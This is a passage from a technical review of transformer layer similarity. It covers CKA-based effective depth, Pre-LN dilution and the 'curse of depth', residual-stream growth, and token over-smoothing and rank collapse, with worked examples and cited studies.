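If every layer does something different, the "effective depth" is 1.71 for 6 layers, 1.94 for 32 and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. The score is therefore not a count of useful layers.

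Simulations with 32 artificial layers confirmed that the low value comes from addition. The score was 99.6% of the number of layers when the states were at right angles to each other. It fell to between 3.1% and 5.6% when only the updates were at right angles, depending on how large the updates were relative to the state.

### Sixteen models against the reference

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen language models, averaged the hidden states of each passage, and computed the score for each model.

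| Model or family | Layers | Score | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (5 models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% below |
| OLMo-2 (3 models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% below |
| Qwen3.5 (5 models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the reference, so their layers are more alike than addition alone would make them. The excess is often small compared with the similarity that addition already produces. The average CKA between neighbouring layers is 0.964 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.901 in the reference, and 0.973 in Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.941.

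Oversized first-token states could have distorted these results. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that when such a state forms in the middle layers, the hidden states of the whole sequence become compressed into fewer directions, and proved that it must have this effect. But all sixteen models fell below the reference when every token's hidden state was rescaled to the same length, and also when the one or three directions of greatest variation were removed. With the second token alone, every model except the six-layer Pythia-70M fell below it.

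Gemma-3-12b is thus an exception only under the default method. Under that method, the 27B version was also above the reference, by 8%, and the 4B version was 2% below it. Gemma normalises the queries and keys that attention uses to compute its scores. Switching this off in the trained models made the anomaly much larger, so the normalisation seems to limit it. An untrained Gemma-3-4B was 44% below the reference, and small versions that the team trained briefly were about 41% below. The design alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the anomaly, which probably depends on scale or long training.

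### Why most models fall below the reference

The reference assumes equal updates and no embedding, so unequal updates or a large embedding could have caused the gap. Gahtan and colleagues tested this with references that used each model's measured values. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reference | Value | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, uncorrelated updates | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| Measured update sizes | 2.49 | 1.48 |
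| Measured update sizes and starting state | 2.49 | 1.48 |
| The same, plus measured correlations between updates | 1.06 | 1.48 |

All sixteen models were still 17% to 77% below the references that included the real sizes and the starting state. Including the correlations as well put every model 3% to 89% above the reference. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates account for most of the original gap. The correlations are clearly strong enough to produce the gap, but the last reference overshoots so far in some models that it gives only a rough idea of how much of the gap they explain.

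Two layers can write in completely different directions and still count as correlated here, if both updates vary in the same way from passage to passage. Suppose one layer adds (s, 0) and the next adds (0, s), where s is a number that differs between passages. The two updates are always at a right angle, but each can be worked out from the other. The hidden state goes from (s, 0) to (s, s), which has a cosine of 0.707 with the old state but a CKA of 1. This may partly explain why Pythia-410m turns its tokens by more than the cosine baseline in the middle layers but scores 24% below the CKA reference. Averaging over passages may also contribute.

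The same effect probably helps explain the scores of untrained models. With random weights, Llama-3.1-8B scores about 1.1, or 43% below the reference. Random weights give the updates nearly unrelated directions, but every update still depends on the same input. Training raised Llama's score to about 1.5, so its layers became less alike, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 1.5 to 1.1. Across the models with a random-weight comparison, training changed the ratio of score to number of layers by at most 0.018.

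Checkpoints saved during training also differ by family. OLMo-2-13B stayed 40–43% below the reference from its starting weights through five trillion tokens, and the 1B version was already about 40% below at its first usable checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrank from 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion. These results don't look like layers starting out distinct and gradually becoming idle during training.

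To test the cause directly, Gahtan and colleagues trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and weakened its residual connections by multiplying the old state by a constant before each addition. A constant of 0.75 gave about the same score as a constant of 1. The score rose from 1.1 to 1.5 with a constant of 0.5 and to 3.2 with 0.25, meaning the layers became less alike, but those two models learned little beyond how often each character occurs.

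### A low score and spare layers

Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low score as a sign of unused layers, and their removal tests support this. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and scores 1.34. When they skipped its layers in order of lowest Block Influence, they could skip two without raising perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by more than 10%. Skipping four raised it by more than that.

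The score is also a poor guide to which layers to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the two layers with the lowest Block Influence raised perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8, while skipping two chosen by their effect on the effective-depth score raised it to 662. A low score does not imply a weak model either. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower score relative to their number of layers did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although they also tended to be larger.

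### Changes that barely affect the score

Rotations don't change CKA, so they don't change the score. CKA also gives little weight to anything that varies only slightly across passages. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which set out the linear version of CKA used here, explains that CKA weights each direction by how much of the variation that direction accounts for.

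Suppose the hidden states contain two unrelated features, the second with a tenth of the variance of the first. If a layer erased the second feature completely, the CKA between its input and output would still be 1/√1.01, or 0.995. The cosine for a typical state would be about 0.95, so CKA is even less sensitive to the loss than the cosine is.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed that this can happen with real data. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. Even at a very high CKA, the artificial data revealed less than the recordings about which one they had to attend to.

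Neural networks do store important features with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report one simple and one complex feature of its input. It got both right on new examples. At the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%, roughly the ratio in the example above. A layer that computed such a complex feature could be essential to the answer even if a similarity plot showed its output as nearly identical to its input.

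## Why later layers have less effect

When updates are equally long and unrelated, each layer turns the hidden state less than the one before because the hidden state grows longer as updates accumulate. The Transformer architecture doesn't fix the length of an update, so a late layer could compensate by adding a longer one. In many Pre-LN models, the late updates aren't long enough to do this. One possible explanation is that the design makes large late updates hard to learn. Another is that the prediction is nearly finished by then, so the model learns to make only small corrections.

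### The same update in a longer stream

A Pre-LN sublayer normalises its copy of the hidden state, so multiplying the state by four does not change the sublayer's output. The state's magnitude matters only when the sublayer adds that output to the original state.

Suppose a token's state is 10 units long and a sublayer adds an update of 5 units at a right angle to it. The state turns by 26.6 degrees and its length rises to 11.2. If the state pointed the same way but were 40 units long, as it might be much later in the network, the same sublayer would again add 5 units, but the state would turn by only 7.1 degrees. Turning it by 26.6 degrees would take an update of 20 units.

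Each later layer applies its own normalisation to the residual stream, so its input depends on the direction of the state but not its length. If a layer changes that direction less, the next layer's input also changes less. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls this "PreNorm dilution".

Dilution affects early updates too, so equally long, unrelated updates all have the same share of the final state. But many later layers compute their outputs from what an early layer added, whereas the last layer's update affects only the prediction. Early layers would therefore probably matter more even if every layer turned the state by the same angle.

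### Obstacles to larger updates

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that a new layer needs an output of length about √l to overwrite the sum of l unrelated updates of length 1.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls a model's weights towards zero, discourages layers from producing longer outputs. Normalisation gives every layer an input of the same length, so a layer needs larger weights to produce a longer output, and weight decay penalises larger weights.

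Normalisation usually ends by multiplying each number in the vector by a learned factor, called a gain. Figliolia and Millidge themselves note that engineers typically exempt gains from weight decay, so larger gains can lengthen a layer's output without incurring the penalty or requiring larger weight matrices.

Trained models seem to use this route. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 open language models from nine families and found that the gains grow with depth, most clearly those before the feed-forward sublayers. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the gains follow the same nearly steady rise. They interpret this rise as a code for each layer's position in the network, while Franke and colleagues think large gains probably produce the large outputs that later layers need. The measurements fit both interpretations but show that weight decay is at most a partial obstacle.

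Figliolia and Millidge also argue that normalisation hides the length of each token's state, which a layer would need to scale its update. Tokens in the same text can have states of different lengths, but the layer gets no direct information about which are long, so it can only match its output to the average token. Suppose a layer has learned to add 20 units because the average state is 40 units long. If the update is at right angles to the state, a state 20 units long turns by 45 degrees, and one 80 units long turns by 14. This makes late updates imprecise, but it doesn't obviously make them too small, because some states turn too far and others not far enough.

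### How fast the stream grows

The stream's growth rate depends on how the updates change with depth. The table starts with an embedding of length 1 and compares three simple rules:

| Rule for each update | Stream length after 32 layers | After 128 layers | Relative size of the 128th update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, at a right angle to the stream | 5.7 | 11.4 | 0.09 |
| Length 1, along the stream | 33 | 129 | 0.008 |
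| 30% of the stream's length, at a right angle | 4.0 | 248 | 0.30 |

Only the bottom rule gives exponential growth, and it is also the only one under which late layers change the state's direction as much as early ones do. Late layers lose their effect when the residual stream grows faster than the updates, however fast the stream itself grows, so exponential growth is not a sign that they have lost it.

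Training greatly changes how fast hidden states grow with depth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked their variance, which is roughly proportional to their squared length, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In the Pre-LN model, variance rose about linearly with depth before training and exponentially after training on 6.3 billion tokens. In the Post-LN model, it stayed roughly constant.

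Peri-LN normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the hidden state then grows at most linearly with depth, and notes that Pre-LN has no such limit. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the hidden state became 4.3 times as long in GPT-2 small and 4.4 times as long in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 times as long in Gemma-2-2B, which uses Peri-LN.

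Csordás and colleagues found that the updates in Llama 3.1 70B don't keep pace with the growth of the residual stream. Figliolia and Millidge added up the angles by which the layers turned each hidden state in models with 18 to 40 layers. The total grew more slowly than the number of layers, so the average layer turned the state less in a deeper model. To keep the number of parameters fixed, they also made the deeper models narrower, from 1,408 numbers per hidden state down to 928, but the narrowing is probably not the main cause. In a modified network with the same dimensions, where a layer's effect doesn't depend on the stream's length, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth.

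### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues call the weakness of late layers the "curse of depth" and trace it to Pre-LN. Their argument concerns a layer's derivative, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. For a Pre-LN sublayer it is

∂h_(l+1)/∂h_l = I + (∂F/∂LN) (∂LN/∂h_l)

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, which passes every change through as it is. The other term comes from the sublayer. Normalisation divides by σ, the standard deviation of the numbers in the hidden state, so the last factor is proportional to 1/σ. If σ is ten times as large late in the network and F is as sensitive as before, the sublayer's term is a tenth as large.

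Sun and colleagues then ask how fast σ grows. They assume that hidden states and weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, and conclude that the variance σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with the number of layers. They also derive an upper limit on how strongly the network's output can depend on its original input. The limit is a product over the layers of

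1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²

where A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, these factors approach 1 so quickly that the product never exceeds a fixed value, however deep the network. Sun and colleagues infer that very late layers behave almost like the identity. If the variance grows linearly, the limit keeps rising with depth and this conclusion doesn't follow.

The paper's abstract says that the variance grows exponentially, but the bounds leave linear growth open. The proof also gives little reason to expect the exponential case. If updates were independent of the stream, as assumed, their variances would simply add up and growth would be linear. The proof gets faster growth by keeping a correlation between the two, which leads to the rule

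σ²_(l+1) = σ²_l (1 + 1/σ_l)

up to constants. Starting from a variance of 1, this rule gives about 250 at layer 32, which is roughly quadratic growth. The exponential bound appears only when the proof replaces σ_l in the fraction with its value at the first layer. The result at layer 32 is then 2³¹, or about two billion.

Kim and colleagues observed exponential growth in trained models, so something the theory leaves out must produce it. The most likely cause is that larger weights or gains make the layers' outputs grow with depth. But larger weights or gains also make F more sensitive, which counteracts the factor 1/σ. If F's sensitivity grows at the same rate as σ, the second term of the derivative doesn't shrink. The argument requires σ to grow quickly while the layers' own scale stays the same, but σ probably grows quickly because that scale increases.

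A derivative close to the identity also doesn't guarantee a small update. A layer that added the same long vector to every state would have a derivative of exactly I, even if it turned all the states by a large angle. Small departures from the identity can also accumulate. If each of 16 layers stretches differences between states by 5% along the same direction, the differences along that direction more than double.

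Sun and colleagues support the theory with plots of the derivatives in LLaMA2-7B. In late layers, the diagonal entries dominate and the rest nearly vanish. However, these plots average over tokens, so positive entries for some tokens can cancel negative ones for others. The matrices also have 4,096 rows and columns, so small entries can add up. If every off-diagonal entry were a random number of typical size 0.01, it would hardly show next to the diagonal entries, but together the off-diagonal entries would still change a typical small difference by 64% of its length.

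### Two models that differ only in normalisation

Sun and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their theory. They trained the two versions of LLaMA-130M already mentioned, one with Pre-LN, where the late layers were similar to each other, and one with Post-LN, where the early layers were. They then removed one layer at a time, without retraining, and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference. In the Post-LN model, the early layers were dispensable but the deeper layers were critical.

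The models differed only in where normalisation was placed, so this must affect which layers a model depends on. A difference in quality is unlikely to explain the result, because perplexity was similar in the paper's training runs at this size, at 26.73 with Pre-LN and 26.95 with Post-LN.

ARC-Easy is not a sensitive test for models this small, though. Most of its questions offer four answers, so guessing gives about 25%. A Pre-LN model of about the same size that Srivastava and Kanan trained on almost five times as much text scored only 35%. Because scores are this close to chance, a layer could be important for predicting text without affecting the score much.

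The controlled comparison also doesn't show much about larger models, because the Post-LN runs with 250 million or more parameters failed, with perplexities over 1,300. For a larger Post-LN model, Sun and colleagues used BERT-Large, where removing late layers did much more damage than removing early ones. But BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so it differs from models such as LLaMA in more than normalisation.

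Over 10,000 training steps in the 130-million-parameter Pre-LN model, variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers. In the late layers, it rose substantially after about 2,000 steps, reaching 175 in the last layer. Smaller initial weights in the feed-forward sublayers didn't prevent this. Most of the growth therefore comes from training rather than from the random initial weights.

Kim and colleagues found that training had a similar effect on how alike the layers were. Their Pre-LN and Peri-LN models, each with 400 million parameters, both started with very similar hidden states across layers. After training on 30 billion tokens, these hidden states were more alike in the Pre-LN model than in the Peri-LN model, which could directly adjust the length of each sublayer's output through a learned gain.

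### Small updates as refinement

A small update from a later layer can still be useful. Figliolia and Millidge favour the architectural explanation, but they acknowledge that the later layers may be refining a prediction step by step, as many numerical methods do.

For example, Newton's method for finding the square root of 2, starting from 1, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, in steps of 0.5, 0.083 and 0.0025. The third step is small because the estimate was already good, yet it reduces the remaining error by a factor of about a thousand. That step is necessary for accuracy to five decimal places but not to two.

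If late layers work like this, the model could learn larger late updates, but they would not help. Some measurements from trained models fit this explanation well. In Llama 3.1 70B, later updates tend to point along the existing state, as expected if they strengthen a prediction already there. Their relative size also drops suddenly near the middle of the network, whereas growth in the stream's norm alone would produce a gradual decline.

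Pre-LN doesn't rule out large late updates either, as the strong later layers of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model show.

Kim and colleagues fixed the output gains of a Peri-LN model at 1, so that every sublayer added an output of the same length. Dilution should be close to its worst under these conditions, and the sublayers' relative contribution did shrink in the deeper layers. Yet the model still reached a lower loss than the Pre-LN model, and letting the gains vary improved the loss only slightly. Diluted late layers may therefore harm performance less than the similarity curves suggest, at least at the tested sizes of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

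However, refinement does not easily explain the LLaMA-130M comparison. Both models had the same task and predicted text about equally well. If the task required small corrections at the end, the late layers of the Post-LN model should have made them too.

Wang and colleagues provide similar evidence from 32-layer models. They scored how strongly pairs of layers beyond the first quarter of the network affect each other. Only about 1% of the scores exceeded 0.45 with Pre-LN, compared with roughly 16% in a design that replaces the running sum with a learned mixture of earlier outputs. They also scored the effect of changing the order of the layers, and about 8% of these scores exceeded 0.15 with Pre-LN, compared with 46% in the other design. They describe the late Pre-LN layers as adding small refinements that can partly substitute for one another.

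Both explanations can be partly right. Pre-LN may make step-by-step refinement the easiest solution to reach in training, even though another design would distribute the computation differently across the same number of layers.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Both explanations predict small updates in late layers, so more similarity measurements won't distinguish between them. A better test is to make large late updates easy to learn, then see whether training produces them and whether the loss falls. If large updates don't help the model, late updates should stay small.

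The modified network of Figliolia and Millidge comes close to this test. It multiplies each update by the length of the state, so a given output turns the state by the same angle however long the state is. It reached a lower loss than the standard design at all five depths they tried, with the largest gains in the deepest models. This result favours the architectural explanation, but the network also removes the part of each update that points along the state and adds a learned gate, and either change could account for some of the gain. The best starting scale for the updates was 1/√l, which makes the turns in late layers small at first.

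Srivastava and Kanan found that depth can become more useful even when the stream is longer, which suggests that length alone is not the problem. Their method controls how strongly each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, as a function of depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's final variance was four times that of the Pre-LN model, but the loss was lower. In a separate series of narrow models, the loss with this method kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, while Pre-LN stopped improving after 256.

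Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which instead restrains the stream's growth. In the same series, its results got worse beyond 96 layers. Sun and colleagues found that it made late layers more important, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible benefit in how models use their depth. The length of the stream is therefore a poor target by itself.

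The role of weight decay would be easy to test in a trained model. An engineer could multiply the outputs of the late layers by 1.1 and measure the loss, then do the same for the early layers as a comparison. If weight decay has kept the late layers' outputs too short, lengthening them should lower the loss, and by more than lengthening the early layers' outputs does. If the late outputs are already at the length that works best, the loss should rise.

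This check would miss late layers that never learned anything worth amplifying. To find those, the engineer would have to retrain the model without weight decay in the late layers. If the refinement explanation is right, those layers' updates should stay small. If weight decay was limiting them, the updates should grow relative to the residual stream, and the model should predict new text better.

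## Checking whether tokens become alike within a layer

A layer can turn every hidden state by a wide angle and still lose information if it turns them all towards the same vector. Once every token of a text has exactly the same state, no later layer can separate them, because attention averages identical vectors and the feed-forward sublayer computes the same result for each. This complete loss of differences between tokens is called rank collapse, and it is the extreme case of over-smoothing in the original sense.

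### Why averaging pulls tokens together

Take three tokens with hidden states A = (6, 0), B = (0, 6) and C = (3, 3). Suppose each token gives half of its attention to itself and a quarter to each of the other two, and leave out the learned value weights for now. The attention output for A is

½ (6, 0) + ¼ (0, 6) + ¼ (3, 3) = (3.75, 2.25)

The average of the three states stays at (3, 3), but A and B are now a quarter as far from it as before. A second round with the same weights quarters the distance again.

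| | A | B | C | Mean pairwise cosine | Mean-row share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Attention output, one round | (3.75, 2.25) | (2.25, 3.75) | (3, 3) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Attention output, two rounds | (3.19, 2.81) | (2.81, 3.19) | (3, 3) | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Old state plus attention output | (9.75, 2.25) | (2.25, 9.75) | (6, 6) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Old state minus half the attention output | (4.13, −1.13) | (−1.13, 4.13) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.16 | 0.33 |

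The residual connection adds the attention output to the old state instead of replacing that state, so the part that the tokens share doubles while their differences grow by a quarter. The tokens still become more alike, but much less than with attention alone. Learned weights can also give the attention output a negative sign, as in the bottom row. The shared part then shrinks faster than the differences, so the tokens become less alike.

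### Two measures of token similarity

Besides the mean pairwise cosine, researchers use the mean-row share, the fraction of the states that their average accounts for. If X has one token per row, and X̄ has the same size but repeats the mean row of X in every row, then

mean-row share = ‖X̄‖² / ‖X‖²

where the double bars again mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For the starting states above, this is 54/90, or 0.60. The share reaches 1 only when all the states are identical.

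If n states have the same length and a mean pairwise cosine of c, the share is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, which is almost equal to c for a long text. *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep* (2023) reports that both measures rise towards 1 in nearly identical patterns in BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Both models use Post-LN, which keeps the states' lengths similar.

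In Pre-LN models, the mean pairwise cosine can be near 1 while the mean-row share is near 0. Suppose the first of 512 tokens has a state of length 310, and the other 511 have identical states of length 1 at a right angle to it. The ratio of lengths is about that in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean pairwise cosine is then 0.996, but the mean-row share is 0.007 because the one long state supplies nearly all of ‖X‖².

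The cosine can also overstate how alike tokens are. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few "rogue dimensions", positions in the vector with unusually large values, dominated the cosine between states. Two tokens can then have a cosine close to 1 and still differ clearly in thousands of other positions that later layers can use.

### Early evidence of collapse

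In the three-token example the attention weights stay fixed, so the differences shrink by the same factor each round. Real attention recomputes the weights from the states, which can speed up the collapse. Dong and colleagues proved that, without residual connections or feed-forward sublayers, the differences after a layer are at most a constant times the cube of the differences before it. Two of the three factors in the cube come from the attention scores. As the tokens become alike, they produce nearly the same scores and so take nearly the same average. The third factor comes from the states that attention averages. If the constant is 1, a difference of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. This is the "doubly exponential" loss of rank in the paper's subtitle.

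Dong and colleagues then removed the residual connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens collapsed quickly in all three. The feed-forward sublayers didn't seem to help, but the researchers caution that these sublayers were receiving inputs unlike those in training. The theory gives less reason than the experiments to expect complete models to avoid collapse. It proves only that some weights prevent collapse when residual connections are present, such as weights that make every attention output zero.

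Shi and colleagues looked for over-smoothing in complete models, measuring 12-layer versions of BERT and two of its relatives, ALBERT and RoBERTa, after fine-tuning them to answer questions. The mean pairwise cosine was high in the last layer, and above 0.9 for ALBERT and RoBERTa. In an ALBERT model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, layer 10 had both the lowest token similarity and the lowest error rate, and both rose in the final two layers. Increasing BERT's depth to 24 layers also did not improve it. These results suggest that over-smoothing hurts performance, but other things change with depth too, including how hard a model is to train.

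Shi and colleagues attributed over-smoothing to Post-LN. They derived a condition under which each layer must bring the tokens closer together. It requires the product of the standard deviations in the layer's two normalisations to exceed a threshold that depends on the weights and is always at least 1. When they checked fine-tuned BERT models, they ignored the weights and compared the product with 1. All the samples from one dataset passed, as did some from two others. The actual threshold can be higher than 1, so the guarantee may not cover all the samples that passed.

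Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, described the same process in terms of signals. Each coordinate of the hidden state forms a signal that varies from patch to patch across an image. The lowest frequency of this signal is its average over all patches, and the higher frequencies hold the differences between patches. They proved that multiplying repeatedly by any softmax attention matrix leaves only the average, which makes attention a low-pass filter.

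Their estimate of how fast the differences between tokens shrink is less informative. It bounds the differences after attention by a factor times the differences before, but that factor is never smaller than the size of the value weights. This holds even for perfectly uniform attention, which removes every difference in one step. The estimate can therefore guarantee shrinkage only when the value weights are small, and small weights also shrink the average.

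With a residual connection, the factor exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees that the differences between tokens shrink. Wang, Zheng and colleagues still considered it "inevitable" that depth dilutes these differences because, they argued, residual connections and feed-forward sublayers amplify the average just as much. They proposed two remedies. One splits each attention matrix into a uniform part and a remainder, and lets the model learn to strengthen the remainder. The remedies improved image classification by up to 1.1%.

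### Weights that keep tokens apart

Dovonon and colleagues dispute that dilution is inevitable. They analysed a simplified Transformer with a residual connection but no normalisation or feed-forward sublayers, and with the same attention matrix A and the same weights at every layer. H stands for the combined value and projection weights. The analysis uses eigenvectors, which are directions that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and eigenvalues, which are the corresponding factors. Each layer multiplies each component of the hidden states by

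1 + λ_H λ_A

where λ_H and λ_A are eigenvalues of H and A. After enough layers, the component with the largest factor, ignoring its sign, dominates all the others.

All eigenvalues λ_A of A lie between −1 and 1. The largest is 1, and it belongs to the pattern in which every token is the same. If the eigenvalues of H are positive, this pattern has the largest factor and the tokens converge. If the eigenvalues of H lie between −1 and 0, the pattern with the smallest λ_A has the largest factor and the tokens do not converge.

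The three-token example follows this rule. Its attention matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. Adding the attention output means λ_H = 1, so each layer multiplies the shared part by 2 and the differences by 1.25. Subtracting half the output means λ_H = −0.5, so the factors become 0.5 and 0.875. After ten such layers, the shared part has shrunk to 0.1% of its original size and the differences only to 26%, so A and B point in almost opposite directions. Without the residual connection, the factor is just λ_H λ_A. The shared part then always dominates, whatever the sign of λ_H, so pure attention can't avoid collapse.

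Tokens that stay apart in this model may still end up on a single line, as A and B do. Dovonon and colleagues count this as rank collapse because the matrix of states has rank one, even though the tokens are not alike.

Their measurements of trained models gave mixed results. In four image models trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike with depth. In a small image model trained on CIFAR-100 they became less alike, and in a version of BERT the similarity went up and down. Attention raised the mean pairwise cosine in all seven unmodified models where they separated the sublayers' effects, while layer normalisation lowered it in five and barely changed it in the other two. Other parts of the model can therefore offset the mixing that attention causes.

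Dovonon and colleagues also trained models with restricted eigenvalues. This changed token similarity in the predicted direction on CIFAR-100 but had little effect on cosine similarity on ImageNet, possibly because negative weights in a Pre-LN normalisation can reverse the effect of H. The theory also describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so it may predict little about a model with 12 layers.

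Another gap in the analysis is its assumption that every token attends to every other. That holds for BERT and image models, but most language models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved a different outcome for a simplified causal model that has no feed-forward sublayers and keeps every state at length 1. If the value matrix is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue is positive, then under mild conditions the tokens gather at two opposite points. If that eigenvalue is zero or negative, they generally don't gather this way.

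Neither similarity measure would detect this. If the tokens split evenly between the two points, the mean pairwise cosine and the mean-row share are both about 0, as they would be for unrelated tokens, even though each token is in one of only two states. A partial collapse can also be hard to see in an average. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes groups of tokens in GPT-2 Medium and in image Transformers that align perfectly with each other while the rest stay distinct.

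### How Post-LN models collapse

The strongest evidence of harm comes from deep Post-LN models. *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) argues that rising token similarity prevents the original design from working at greater depth. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows the process from the random starting weights to a failed training run.

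In an untrained causal model, attention weights are nearly uniform, so each token receives roughly the average of all tokens up to and including itself. Let t be the mean-row share, and let s be the amount of attention, which compares the scale of the attention weights with the size of the state their output joins. For a long text, the formula for the expected rise in t at one attention step comes close to

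Δt = s t (1 − t) / (1 + s t)

With standard starting weights, s is 1/9. At t = 0.5, the rise is 0.026. The feed-forward sublayer causes a decrease, but of no more than about 0.011.

An increase of 0.026 is small, but it compounds across layers. Rearranging the formula shows that each step multiplies t/(1 − t), the ratio of the shared part to the rest, by exactly 1 + s. At 10/9 per layer, this ratio grows by a factor of 157 over 48 layers. Without the feed-forward sublayers, a model that started at t = 0.1 would end at about t = 0.95.

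The derivation assumes perfectly uniform attention and the same cosine between every pair of tokens. In untrained 48-layer models, the measured increases matched the predictions in sign and roughly in size, but visibly departed from the predicted curves. In a more direct test, subtracting the uniform average from the attention matrix removed most of the increase, which is good evidence that averaging causes it.

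A model can still train stably when token similarity is high at the start. Wang, Han and colleagues trained 48-layer Post-LN language models with 180 million parameters on C4. With a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, the model trained stably for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, token similarity in the last layer and the training loss both jumped around step 2,644. The two runs had the same design and initialisation scheme, so the initial rise in similarity can't be the whole cause. The paper doesn't explain what triggers the jump at a particular step.

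Training fails to undo the damage because the gradients shrink as they travel back from the output to the early layers. In a Post-LN model, the gradient passes through every normalisation, and each one divides it by the size of the state being normalised. After collapse, further training makes these states larger, so the gradient shrinks more at each normalisation. If every sublayer reduced it by 10%, only about 0.02% would remain after 80 sublayers. In the collapsing run, most of the measured sublayers began to shrink the gradient shortly after the jump, and within ten training steps the gradients in early layers had fallen by orders of magnitude. Pre-LN avoids this because its residual path lets the gradient bypass the normalisations.

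A collapsed model has the same hidden state at every position, so it must make the same prediction everywhere. The best it can do is predict each token with a probability equal to its frequency. Three further runs, with maximum learning rates from 0.0012 to 0.0018, all collapsed, and their losses then stayed close to the loss from this strategy. Once a model predicts these frequencies exactly, the gradients for the weights in its collapsed layers are zero.

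### The benefit of dilution

A Pre-LN attention sublayer in an untrained model mixes tokens in the same way, but its output joins a residual stream that keeps growing. The amount of attention s therefore falls with depth, roughly as 1/l at layer l. The effect on token similarity can be large:

| | s at layer 1 | s at layer 48 | Growth of t/(1 − t) over 48 layers | Final t, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
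| Post-LN | 1/9 | 1/9 | 157 times | 0.95 |
| Pre-LN, if s falls exactly as 1/l | 1/9 | 1/432 | 1.6 times | 0.15 |

The Pre-LN row exaggerates the contrast for these starting weights. Each layer initially adds so little that the squared length of the stream takes many layers to double, and s falls more slowly than 1/l until then. Wang, Han and colleagues measured a difference in the same direction, with token similarity rising more gradually in the Pre-LN model.

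The dilution that makes neighbouring layers alike therefore also makes tokens become alike more slowly. This fits Guan and He's results on citation networks, where only the Pre-LN version stayed accurate at 256 layers. It also complicates any attempt to make late layers more influential, because enlarging all their updates would also enlarge the output of attention and so mix tokens more, unless the learned weights counteract this.

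### Idle heads in trained models

Trained Pre-LN language models can still work when their token representations are very similar. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, ran two of these models on retrieval tasks with 2,000-token inputs. The mean pairwise cosine similarity stayed around 0.9 through most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B and around 0.7 in Pythia-2.8B, then fell to about 0.3 near the last layer in both. Identical states could never separate again, so the tokens must have kept some differences throughout, and the last layers made those differences more prominent.

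Much of that similarity may come from a direction that nearly all tokens share, whatever text they come from, rather than from mixing within the text. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states from a multilingual sample. The average exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in all the models tested, from five families, and reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In four of the families, it dropped sharply in the last two layers. A shared direction would produce the same curve that Hoang and colleagues saw.

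Trained models also limit how much attention mixes tokens. Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. That token's value vector is usually very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined one such head in Gemma 7B, which becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token.

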